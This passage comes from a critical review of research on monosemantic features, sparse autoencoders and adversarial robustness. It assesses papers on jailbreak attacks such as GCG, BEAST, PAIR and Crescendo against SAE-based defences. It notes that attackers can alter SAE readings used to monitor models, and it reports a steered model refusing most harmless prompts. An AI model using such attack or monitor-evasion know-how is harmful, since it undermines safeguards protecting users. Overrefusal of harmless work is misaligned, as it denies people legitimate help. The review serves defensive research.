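Sparsity could plausibly explain the rest. In another appendix table, Zhang and colleagues vary how many of the SAE's 2,048 elements may be active. With 90% wrong labels, accuracy was 34.5% without an SAE, 38.9% with 1,024 active elements, 43.1% with 512, and about 46% with 256 or fewer. With correct labels, reducing the number to 64 lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. They don't give purity scores for these versions, so the table can't show whether having fewer active elements helps because the elements are purer or just because the classifier has less to overfit. An untrained SAE with the same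 number of active elements would have been a useful control.

### MonoLoRA

The same team also tried the idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning such a model on an unrelated task can weaken its refusals. The usual cheap way to fine-tune is LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix *W*₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices *A* and *B*, so that the layer computes

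*W*₀*x* + *ABx*.

Zhang and colleagues call their version MonoLoRA. It puts a ReLU at every step of the learned part:

*W*₀*x* + ReLU(*A* · ReLU(*B* · ReLU(*x*))).

They fine-tuned the model on SST2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, or on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers. Then they gave it prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and had two other models score its responses. Lower scores are better. The ShieldGemma score is an average over four kinds of harm.

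| Fine-tuning | ShieldGemma | BeaverTails judge | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83 | 20.90 | 88.65 (SST2), 10.21 (Dolly) |
| SST2, LoRA | 7.90 | 20.60 | 92.78 |
| SST2, MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.00 | 94.84 |
| Dolly, LoRA | 6.12 | 23.80 | 14.08 |
| Dolly, MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.60 | 14.48 |

The improvement from 7.90 to 3.53 after fine-tuning on SST2 is large, but the second judge's scores showed little improvement and no damage from ordinary LoRA. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the ShieldGemma score barely changed.

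Strangely, the SST2 model also got a better ShieldGemma score than the model had before fine-tuning. MonoLoRA was meant to preserve safety training, and fine-tuning on film reviews is unlikely to add to it. The model may have learned to answer "positive" or "negative", as its training prompt required, and given short, harmless answers to other prompts too. Zhang and colleagues don't print the responses, so this is only a guess.

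The paper uses the share of zeros among MonoLoRA's intermediate activations as a proxy for monosemanticity. This share was between 37% and 46% in all four measurements, across both Dolly and SST2, so if sparsity protected the model after fine-tuning on SST2, it should have had a similar effect after Dolly. The zeros also don't show that the remaining activations each represent a single concept. The layers that MonoLoRA modifies read from the residual stream, where individual axes have no special status, and a ReLU there just sets the negative values on each axis to zero. A simpler explanation for any benefit is that the ReLUs limit how much fine-tuning can change the model.

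### One feature against the difference of two

Zhang and colleagues also try to explain their results with a small theoretical example. It has two concepts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each zero with probability 0.2 and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂ and 0 otherwise. The network can keep only one number. A monosemantic network keeps *x*₁, and a polysemantic one keeps *x*₁ − *x*₂, the antipodal pair from the toy models.

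To compare them, they use a measure of how well a feature separates the two classes,

*J* = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₀| / (*σ*₀*σ*₁),

where *μ* and *σ* are the feature's mean and standard deviation within each class. With correct labels, the class means are 0.41 apart for *x*₁ and 0.75 apart for *x*₁ − *x*₂, while the standard deviations are similar. *J* is 6.2 for the monosemantic feature and 10.2 for the polysemantic one.

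Now flip each label with probability *η*. Each labelled class becomes a mixture of the two true classes, and the distance between the means shrinks by the same factor for both features. What differs is the spread. If a share *a* of a labelled class truly belongs to class 0, its variance is

*aσ*₀² + (1 − *a*)*σ*₁² + *a*(1 − *a*)(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)².

The last term grows with the squared distance between the true classes, which is 0.16 for *x*₁ and 0.56 for *x*₁ − *x*₂, so it penalises the polysemantic feature for keeping the classes further apart. Both features have a *J* of about 2.1 at *η* = 0.25. Above that, the monosemantic feature has a slightly higher *J*, for example 0.77 compared with 0.72 at *η* = 0.4. Zhang and colleagues cite this theorem as an explanation for the robustness of monosemantic features.

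The reversal depends on how the features are scaled, because multiplying a feature by a constant multiplies the numerator of *J* by that constant and the denominator by its square. Dividing *x*₁ − *x*₂ by √2 does not make the classes harder to separate, but it multiplies *J* by √2, which gives the polysemantic feature the higher *J* at every noise rate below 0.5. The theorem's other claim, that noise reduces *J* by a larger proportion for the polysemantic feature, holds however the features are scaled.

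*J* is also a poor guide to accuracy in this example. The label is 1 exactly when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive, so a classifier with the polysemantic feature can be right every time. With *x*₁ alone, the best cut-off is 0.375 and gives 77% accuracy. Random label flips at a rate below 50% don't move either cut-off, so given enough data the polysemantic feature keeps its whole advantage. It would also keep that advantage under attack because, as in Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, an attack that changes the classifier's answer also changes the correct label. The polysemantic feature is better here only because the label depends on the difference between the two concepts, and *x*₁ would be better if the label depended on *x*₁ alone.

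The proof for noisy inputs has a similar problem. If each concept receives independent noise with variance *λ*², the noise in *x*₁ − *x*₂ has variance 2*λ*². *J* then favours *x*₁ once *λ* reaches 0.55, which is more than half the range of the concepts. Dividing *x*₁ − *x*₂ by √2 makes the noise equal for both features, and the classes are still further apart for the polysemantic feature (0.53 against 0.41).

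A larger toy experiment, with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions, gives better support because it measures accuracy directly. The monosemantic model stored only 20 of the concepts. It was less accurate than the overlapping model on clean data (50% against 58%), but more accurate with 90% wrong labels (31% against 26%) and with noisy inputs (19% against 16%). However, the concepts were active 80% of the time, and ordinary training tends to avoid overlap between features that are active so often.

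### From noise to attacks

Zhang and colleagues report no adversarial attacks in either version of their paper, including the appendices. Their released code includes instructions for experiments with clean data, wrong labels, Gaussian and uniform noise, and small training sets, but not for PGD or any other attack.

Zhang and colleagues are a little more careful in the conference version. In the abstract, they claim gains on "robustness-related tasks" and more robust decision boundaries "under noise", and neither qualification was in the preprint. In the conclusion, they still say that monosemantic features have a general sense of robustness.

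The gains of two to four points against noise are weak evidence of adversarial robustness, because random changes are much less effective than aimed ones. On a 224 by 224 colour picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 has an L2 size of about 230. The SimCLR classifier still got 28.9% of pictures right with this noise. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network, which is larger, got only 0.1% right under attacks of L2 size 3.

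There are also reasons to doubt that these networks would resist an adversarial attack. The SAE version uses the unmodified SimCLR network, so an attacker can move the SAE's input as far as before. The non-negative network's training rewards any pattern that two versions of a picture share, including the faint ones that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs. These patterns stay fragile even when each has its own neuron. This prediction has not been tested, and a test would need care because TopK and ReLU can both mask the gradients that PGD relies on.

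Even the noise results may not generalise far. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAE codes from language models on 113 classification datasets, including with wrong labels, scarce data and shifts between training and test data. Adding classifiers trained on SAE codes to a set of standard methods brought no consistent overall improvement. The models were not image networks, but the comparison was stricter, because it measured SAE classifiers against the best of several alternatives. Zhang and colleagues mostly compared against a single way of training a linear classifier. At a noise rate of 95%, they also tried a loss designed for wrong labels. It raised accuracy too, and combining it with monosemantic features worked better than either alone.

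Most later experiments with real attacks have addressed slightly different questions. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tested sparsity, which does not guarantee monosemanticity. It found that sparse representations were more robust to four attacks, including PGD with 40 steps and the Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so is harder to defeat by masking them. Other groups have attacked SAEs themselves or, as in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language models with SAEs built into them.

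## 2025 to 2026: sparse autoencoders under attack and as a defence

Some researchers have attacked SAEs to find out whether their readable features stay the same when someone edits the input. Others have used SAEs to protect models from attack. The results of the first group matter to the second, because a model that computes from an SAE's code will be fragile if a small edit to the input can replace most of that code.

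### How stable the readings are

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how stable SAE codes are on language models. Ideally, texts about nearly the same things should get nearly the same code, and unrelated texts should get different codes. Nobody can directly measure which concepts a text contains, so Li and colleagues compare texts by edit distance, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. By this standard, an SAE is fragile if changing a single token can make a text's code very different, or make it resemble the code of an unrelated text.

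Edit distance is a rough measure of difference in meaning. Changing one word can reverse what a sentence means, and two paraphrases may share hardly any words. The texts were also short. The news headlines had 5 to 10 tokens, so replacing one token changed 10% to 20% of the input.

The experiments tested SAEs for Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The texts were harmful instructions, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science. For whole codes, the experiments measured overlap, the share of the *k* strongest dictionary elements that two texts have in common. The attacker tried either to reduce overlap with the original text or to increase overlap with an unrelated one. For single elements, the experiments measured whether the attacker could switch a chosen element on or off.

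In the main experiment, on harmful instructions with the larger Gemma model, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original code to about 20% to 30%. When the attacker instead aimed for an unrelated text, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. The attacks flipped over 60% of the selected single elements, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. These figures average over every position where the new token could go, so an attacker who chose the best position would probably have a larger effect.

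The attacks consistently failed to switch on the elements with the lowest activations. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these are dead, meaning no input activates them.

They also picked several elements with clear, consistent meanings from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and switched those off too. They give no success rate, but their examples show that an element's activation can still be unstable even when its meaning is clear.

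For comparison, they asked another language model to replace one word with a synonym. Overlap with the original code fell to between 66% and 73%, so even a harmless synonym can replace about 30% of the strongest elements. None of the selected single elements switched on or off. As with pixels, an untargeted edit does much less damage than an attack.

### Whether the model's activations changed too

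The readings could change because the SAE is unstable or because the language model represents the attacked text differently. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to detect properties such as whether a text was harmful or whether a headline was about business. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On the attacked texts, the probes' miss rates rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

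Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks don't substantially alter the model's internal representations. The probes support only the narrower claim that the activations still encoded whether the text was harmful. A probe measures a single direction, and the larger Gemma model has 3,584 dimensions, so the activations could move a long way without changing the probe's output. An SAE with 131,000 elements should also represent much more than whether a text is harmful. A more convincing test would measure how far the activations moved, relative to the usual distances between them, and compare this with the change in the SAE's code.

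It is nevertheless easy to see how a small movement could produce a large change in the code. Suppose an SAE keeps only its strongest element, and two of its elements, "crime" and "violence", have directions 26 degrees apart:

crime = (0.974, 0.225)

violence = (0.974, −0.225)

If the activations are *h* = (1, 0.01), the readings are 0.977 for crime and 0.972 for violence, so the SAE keeps only crime. If *h* moves to (1, −0.01), a shift of 2% of its length, the SAE keeps only violence, and the two codes do not overlap. The reconstruction moves from (0.952, 0.220) to (0.952, −0.220), a distance of 0.44, or 22 times as far as *h* moved. A probe for harm that reads the first coordinate would give exactly 1 both times.

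A TopK SAE can also switch between two perpendicular elements, but only when the input contains both features at similar strength. When elements overlap, one strong feature alone can give several neighbouring elements similar readings, and the cut-off may fall among them. The large Gemma dictionary has about 37 elements for each dimension, so much overlap is unavoidable. The Gemma SAEs use a different rule, JumpReLU, which sets readings below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1, a reading of 0.99 becomes 0 and one of 1.01 stays at 1.01.

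If crowding contributes to instability, larger dictionaries should be less stable, and the synonym test slightly supports this. For the smaller Gemma model, the remaining overlap was 73.4% with 16,000 elements and 70.9% with 65,000. For the larger one, it was 71.5% with 16,000 and 68.7% with 131,000. Researchers often enlarge a dictionary to get more specific features, but doing so may make its readings slightly less stable.

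In this example, the overlap measure counts replacing "crime" with "violence" as a complete change, though a person might draw the same conclusion from both descriptions. It also counts a barely active element as much as the strongest one. An overlap of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the meaning has gone. Even so, anyone who uses raw SAE readings to monitor a model should expect that an attacker can often change them.

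### Using disturbed concepts to detect attacks

If attacks disturb the readings, the disturbance might reveal them. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea on image classifiers. Part of its autoencoder learns concepts that people chose in advance, such as "beard". For training, a vision-language model labels whether each concept is present in a picture, and a segmentation model marks where. A second part works like an ordinary SAE and captures whatever the chosen concepts leave out.

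The autoencoder gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues treat the score as a probability and compute its entropy, which is low when the score is close to 0 or 1 and high when it is close to 0.5. They flag pictures with high entropy as adversarial. They measure success by AUC, the probability that a random adversarial picture gets a higher entropy than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

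They tested a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 on celebrity faces labelled by gender and on ImageNet. On the faces, the AUC was 0.974 for the transformer and 0.940 for the ResNet, compared with 0.901 and 0.896 for the best of six other detection methods. On ImageNet, it was 0.948 and 0.869, compared with 0.876 and 0.828 for the best other method.

All the adversarial images came from the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, and the attack did not account for the detector. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the entropy normal, and the results don't show how hard such a change would be to find.

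The ImageNet results are also odd. For the ResNet, the detector uses the ninth layer, where the average entropy was 0.186 for adversarial pictures and 0.185 for the originals. An AUC of 0.869 is possible with such similar averages only if the two distributions have very different shapes. In the transformer, adversarial ImageNet pictures had lower entropy than clean ones in the first layer (0.171 against 0.225) but higher entropy in the layer the detector used (0.213 against 0.198). A rule that depends so much on the choice of layer may not work for other attacks.

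The detector only reads activations, so it leaves the classifier's robust accuracy unchanged, and Ding and colleagues say they are not proposing a new defence. They also fine-tuned the classifier on a mixture of clean and adversarial pictures, which is a form of adversarial training. This greatly improved accuracy on adversarial pictures, for example from 39.8% to 80.5% for the ResNet on faces and from 11.8% to 35.0% for the transformer on ImageNet. They used the concept scores only to predict which layers would benefit most from fine-tuning, and the predictions were fairly good. The results table omits accuracy on clean pictures after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost there, if any.

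In a further experiment, the researchers fed edited concepts back into the classifier. When it mistook a man for a woman, they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1, which often corrected the answer. This is good evidence that the classifier uses these concepts, but such editing can't protect a classifier in use, because the editor has to know the right answer to decide which way to move the scores.

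### Running a language model through an SAE

For language models, robustness usually means resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether inserting an SAE into a model makes the model harder to jailbreak. The researchers inserted an SAE that others had already trained into a middle layer of each of six models, without changing the models' weights. The later layers then received the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* instead of the original activations *h*.

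The main attack was GCG, which uses gradients to find a suffix that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The researchers ran it against the original models and against the protected ones, where the gradients passed through the SAE. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded. The researchers made the "transferred" suffixes for the original model and then used them on the protected one. They made the "direct" suffixes for the protected model itself.

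| Model | Original, no suffix | Original, GCG | With SAE, no suffix | With SAE, transferred | With SAE, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
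| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

For six models, GCG's success rate was at least 29 percentage points lower in direct attacks on the protected version than in attacks on the original. For a seventh, Qwen 2.5 7B, it fell less, from 58.8% to 38.2%. This is the strongest evidence so far that computing through an SAE can make a model harder to attack.

However, the results on the two Llama models and Mistral cast doubt on the direct attack. The protected Llama 8B answered 26.1% of harmful requests with no suffix, but only 14.2% with a suffix designed to make it answer. An attacker can leave the suffix out, so the true success rate is at least 26.1%. On Llama 70B, the direct attack did worse than the transferred one (5.5% against 18.1%), and on Mistral it did no better than using no suffix. Even with the best of the three results for each protected model, success is still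 23 to 39 points lower than on the original. But when an attack with full access does worse than one without it, as happened on both Llama models, the usual explanation is that the optimisation failed.

Gradient masking may still explain the researchers' results, although they rule it out because gradients pass through the SAE. Gradients also passed through k-winners-take-all but were little use to an attacker, and an SAE's inactive elements pass back no gradient.

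The researchers' measurements of the optimisation are consistent with this. On Llama 8B, inserting the SAE raised the attack's final loss from 0.82 to 1.08. It also raised the average cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps from 0.50 to 0.80, which the researchers interpret as stagnation. They attribute the stagnation to the SAE leaving fewer useful directions for an attack, but it could equally mean that this attack gets stuck where another would not.

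Running GCG for longer would help to decide between these explanations. The researchers did so for two models, extending the search from 500 to 1,500 steps. Suffixes made for the original models did not become more effective when transferred to the protected ones. For suffixes made against the protected models, the reported success rates are for transfer to the original models, and they rose from 32% to 38% for Gemma 9B and from 24% to 64% for Llama 8B. The longer search clearly found better suffixes, but these figures do not show how well they worked on the protected models.

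A second attack, BEAST, doesn't need gradients, so it could have settled the question, but it was too weak to test the defence. Its average success rate was 20.4% on the original models and 9.8% on the protected ones. Even on the original models, though, it mostly did worse than sending the harmful request without a suffix. The original Mistral answered 48.6% of plain harmful requests and only 26.0% of those with a BEAST suffix.

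### Sparsity, depth and damage

The same researchers varied how many SAE elements could be active. On Gemma 9B, suffixes made for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active elements and 21.2% with about 310. On Llama 8B, the success rate rose from 0.5% with 32 active elements to 2.3% with 256. They call this a dose-response relationship between sparsity and robustness.

All these figures come from transferred attacks, which makes them hard to interpret. When the researchers tried suffixes from one unprotected model on a different unprotected model, the median success rate was only 8.75%. A very sparse SAE reconstructs activations less faithfully, so it changes the model more. The suffixes might then fail because the model is different, as they do when transferred between unprotected models, rather than because of sparsity itself.

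The attack's success also depended heavily on the SAE's layer. On Gemma 9B, transferred suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with the SAE in layer 5, 13.9% in layer 20 and 51.4% in layer 35. An early SAE may remove the attack before later layers process it. But its reconstruction error also passes through more of the network, so it probably changes the model's behaviour more.

The side effects of the protection are also unclear. The researchers judge them by how often a model answers harmful requests without a suffix, and they don't report a general test of ability. On Gemma 9B, that rate fell from 29.6% to 1.8% after they inserted the SAE. The rate would fall whether the model had become better at refusing harmful requests or worse at answering any request.

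Their explanation of how suffixes work is also open to doubt. They found that different GCG and BEAST suffixes activate similar SAE elements, and concluded that attacks converge on a shared set of features. The average similarity between suffixes was 0.36, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random texts. But random texts were almost as similar to one another (0.33), so any group of similar texts might produce the same pattern.

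If reconstruction error provides the protection, it should help less in a model that is already robust. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs with the same number of active elements reconstruct the activations of robust image classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which would leave less error to filter out an attack.

### Strengthening one refusal feature

Other defences use an SAE to steer a model by changing the strength of features connected with refusal and passing the result back to the model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They looked at which features were active when the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, then tested which of these increased refusals when strengthened. They chose one and fixed it at a strength of 10 or 12 throughout.

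The table compares this with prompting the model to consider safety before answering. WildGuard is a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of which imitate jailbreaks. Crescendo is an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns. MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Phi-3 Mini | Refuses harmful prompts | Crescendo success | Refuses harmless prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
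|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse many more harmful prompts, but at the higher setting it also refused two thirds of the harmless ones and failed most of the mathematics problems. A few sentences of instructions worked slightly better than steering against Crescendo and left the model's abilities almost intact. Crescendo is a general attack, so these results don't show what an attacker who knew about the steered feature could do.

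The model did not refuse any of the benchmark questions, so refusals can't explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features that control refusal may be entangled with the model's general abilities. They also point out that a feature can control refusal without being monosemantic. Alternatively, any large, constant push may take the activations into a range where the later layers work badly. Pushing equally hard in a random direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

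### What steering adds to the model

Steering differs from running a model through an SAE because steering usually keeps the reconstruction error. If *e* = *h* − *ĥ* is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and someone changes the code from *z* to *z* + Δ, the later layers receive

*D*(*z* + Δ) + *c* + *e* = *h* + *D*Δ.

Everything cancels except the original activations and the added vector *D*Δ. The model therefore keeps all the information in those activations, including anything an attacker put there, and does not have to compute from a sparse code.

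Adding a fixed steering vector has a limited effect on robustness. Suppose the model refuses when *w* · *h* exceeds some threshold. Adding a vector *v* to *h* raises this score by *w* · *v* for every prompt, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. An attacker who can change *h* by *δ* still changes the score by *w* · *δ*. The attacker needs a larger change to avoid a refusal, but harmless prompts are also closer to being refused. Real models are not linear after the steered layer, so this is only an approximation, but it fits the increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

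In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of steering with a better choice of features. They compared SAE readings for the words of a harmful request when it appeared alone and when it appeared inside a jailbreak prompt. They then used statistical tests to pick out the features that consistently differed, and steered these back towards their values in the plain request. Effective protection often needed tens or hundreds of features. Because the push is the same for every prompt, they could calculate one vector in advance and add it without running the SAE, and the results matched those from running it to within rounding error.

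Assogba and colleagues tested four models on thirteen jailbreaks. The most demanding was PAIR, in which another language model rewrites a harmful request up to twenty times, adapting it to the target's answers. PAIR uses no gradients or information about the steering vector. The table gives safety scores under PAIR, where 100 would mean no harmful answers. "Dense" steering adds the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, without using an SAE. They set the steering strength so that no measure of ability (knowledge, instruction-following or fluency) fell by more than 10 or 25 points.

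| Model | No defence | Dense, 10 points | SAE, 10 points | Dense, 25 points | SAE, 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 | 48.4 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 | 27.5 | 62.9 |

SAE steering beat dense steering on every model, sometimes by a wide margin, whether ability was allowed to fall by up to 10 points or up to 25. But at the 10-point limit, most PAIR attacks still worked. OpenAI's moderation filter, which doesn't alter the model, did better than SAE steering on all four models at that limit, with scores between 36 and 43 in its better setting. At the 25-point limit, SAE steering did better than the filter on every model except Gemma 9B.

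On the twelve jailbreaks other than PAIR, some other methods achieved higher safety scores than SAE steering with smaller losses of ability. With ability losses limited to 10 points, SAE steering raised Llama's safety score from 67.5 to 74.1, while a reminder to behave responsibly raised it to 77.3 and left its abilities unchanged. On Qwen, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand attacks on its internal activations, reached a safety score of 79.5 and lowered average ability by 1.7 points. SAE steering reached 70.4 and lowered average ability by 5.3 points.

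### Whether the features' meanings matter

Assogba and colleagues provide useful evidence on whether monosemanticity explains the benefit of SAE steering. When they removed their feature selection on Llama and ranked features only by how much they changed, the model became very safe but almost useless, so a sparse dictionary was not enough by itself. They also tried thirteen SAEs with different levels of sparsity on the Gemma models and found that neither sparsity nor reconstruction quality was consistently related to how well steering worked. This contrasts with the dose-response result for running a model through an SAE.

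The features they selected are also not especially meaningful. On Llama, the top feature responds to text about legal limits on free speech, which seems relevant, but the second has no discernible pattern and the third responds to stories about musicians. Steering with these features doesn't require anyone to understand what they represent. All of the top 25 became weaker inside a jailbreak prompt, and only six were active there. Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that a plain harmful request would activate.

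The SAE seems to have helped because it divides the difference between two sets of prompts into many small parts, so a statistical test can discard the irrelevant ones. The remaining parts make a better steering vector than the plain average. This result doesn't show that a network with less interference would be harder to attack, because the method leaves the network and its interference unchanged.

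### Classifiers that are sparse from the start

Building sparsity into a classifier gives a more direct test, because the classifier then has to rely on it. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* does this with principal component analysis, which summarises each picture by a few weighted sums of its pixels. In the sparse version, most of the weights are zero, so each sum uses only a few pixels. An SAE's code is sparse in a different sense, in that few of its elements are active on any one input.

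The paper proves how much protection this gives when a linear classifier uses the sums. If *W* contains the pixel weights and *u* the classifier's weights, the score is *u* · *Wx*, and an L∞ attacker with budget *ε* can change it by at most

*ε* · ‖*W*ᵀ*u*‖₁.

An L2 attacker can change the score by at most *ε* · ‖*W*ᵀ*u*‖₂, so the prediction is provably safe as long as the score is further than that from the decision boundary.

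A weighted sum that gives 100 pixels a weight of 0.1 each has a weight vector of L2 length 1, and so does one that gives 4 pixels a weight of 0.5 each. An L2 attacker can therefore change either sum by up to *ε*, but an L∞ attacker can change the first by up to 10*ε* and the second by up to 2*ε*.

The sparse sum may also contain less of the signal. If the two classes differ by 0.2 in every pixel, their average scores are 2.0 apart with the dense sum and 0.4 apart with the sparse sum. This gap shrinks by the same factor of five as the attacker's influence, so robustness is unchanged. If the classes instead differ by 1.0 in the 4 chosen pixels and by 0.02 in the other 96, the gap is 0.59 with the dense sum and 2.0 with the sparse sum, and the sparse classifier is about 17 times as robust against an L∞ attack.

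Sparsity helps in the last case because it makes the classifier drop 96 pixels that an attacker can easily reverse. Tsipras and colleagues found the same thing when they left weakly informative pixels out of their digit classifier. None of this requires a weighted sum to represent a single concept.

Weight-sparse transformers, language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, would allow a similar comparison in larger networks. A fair test would match a sparse and a dense model on ordinary performance, attack each one directly, and check that no attack is less effective than leaving the input unchanged.

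## August 2025: changing superposition and robustness in turn

A sparse autoencoder doesn't change how much a network's own features overlap, so the defences built on SAEs could not show whether reducing that overlap makes a network harder to attack. In August 2025, Gorton and Lewis tested this more directly. In toy models, they changed superposition and measured vulnerability, and they also trained models against attacks and measured superposition. In an image classifier they ran only the second experiment, which shows how robust training affects a network's features but not whether reducing their overlap makes the network robust.

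### Sparser data in the toy model

Gorton and Lewis trained copies of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, each on data of a different sparsity. They attacked the copies either with the perturbations that Elhage and colleagues calculated from the weights, or with a single gradient step after adding a little random noise to the input to avoid gradient masking.

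Superposition began once each feature was active less than about 59% of the time. Below about 25%, the models packed features more tightly than antipodal pairs allow. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, and under the calculated attacks the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

The experiment isolates superposition less cleanly than that figure suggests, because Gorton and Lewis, like Elhage and colleagues, varied superposition through the sparsity of the data. A single trained model would probably show a different vulnerability on sparser data, where more outputs are zero and the ReLU keeps some of the attacker's changes from reaching the output. This effect works against the trend Gorton and Lewis found, so the trend may well be real. Attacking every model on the same inputs would help separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. Stevinson and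 colleagues later avoided this problem by changing the width of the hidden layer instead of the sparsity.

### The arrangement of features

Robustness temporarily improved near the point where features form antipodal pairs, even though superposition was still increasing. Gorton and Lewis found this surprising and left it for later work. They also noticed that models with the same overall superposition could differ in their robustness to L2 attacks. Both observations suggest that robustness depends partly on how the features are arranged, which can't be fully determined from the number of features per dimension.

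An example with four features in two dimensions shows what it can miss. Suppose the input is blank, there are no biases, and the attacker has an L2 budget of *ε*. The features can point in the four compass directions, forming two antipodal pairs, or lie within a half circle at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Both arrangements have two features per dimension, and in both the attacker can move any single output by at most √2 · *ε*.

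The total damage is different. With antipodal pairs, whatever raises one output lowers its partner, and the ReLU turns the lowered one into zero. The squared error over all four outputs can't exceed 2*ε*². In the half circle, the attacker can raise all four outputs together and reach 4*ε*². Three features at 0, 45 and 90 degrees already allow 4*ε*². A model that moved from those three features to two antipodal pairs would store more features and be less vulnerable, so a dip of this kind need not be a statistical accident. (The half circle is an extreme case, since its errors on clean data would be large too. Trained models lie somewhere in between.)

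### Training the toy model against attacks

Gorton and Lewis then held sparsity fixed and trained the toy models on attacked inputs, and the number of features per dimension fell. This is better evidence than the sparsity experiment because the robust and ordinary models learn from the same underlying data and can be compared on the same inputs.

Features per dimension is an ambiguous measure because it depends on the lengths of the feature directions. It falls when a model drops features, but also when a model keeps them all and shortens their directions, which makes every output less sensitive to the input without changing any angle. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* largely resolves this ambiguity by counting the features whose directions had shrunk to almost nothing. At four sparsity levels, adversarially trained models had dropped more features than ordinary ones. However,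 the study covers only sparsities from 0.78 to 0.90, a range chosen because the effect is consistent there. It excludes sparsities of 0.7 or less, where both kinds of model drop most features, and 0.98 or more, where both keep all of them.

The robust models were less vulnerable to attack than we would expect of ordinary models with the same superposition, measured in features per dimension. The arrangement of the features probably explains part of this. In Gorton and Lewis's comparison, the non-robust models had about twice the mean interference of the robust ones. Adversarial training penalises a model for the damage an attack does, and the four-feature example shows that a model can reduce this damage by rearranging its features as well as by dropping them. It can also adjust the biases, which the measure ignores.

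*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* offers a more specific explanation, that adversarial training favours antipodal pairs. For each feature, it adds up the overlaps with all the other features, and the features that remain after adversarial training have totals near −1. An antipodal pair gives −1, but so does any group of equally long directions that sum to zero. For example, the 120-degree star of fur, wheels and water gives −½ − ½ = −1, and a pentagon also gives −1, even though its neighbouring features overlap positively. The totals are therefore consistent with antipodal pairs but don't rule out these other arrangements. Counting the individual overlaps near −1 would be a better test of the explanation.

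The two experiments support each other reasonably well for the toy model. Increasing superposition usually reduces robustness, and adversarial training reduces superposition while increasing robustness. But adversarial training changes the lengths, angles and biases at once, so the second experiment doesn't show how much of the gain in robustness comes from having fewer overlapping features.

### Reconstruction loss as a stand-in for superposition

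For a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction loss of SAEs as a proxy for superposition. If many features overlap in a layer, an SAE limited to a few active elements should reconstruct the activations poorly. A lower loss at the same number of active elements would suggest less interference.

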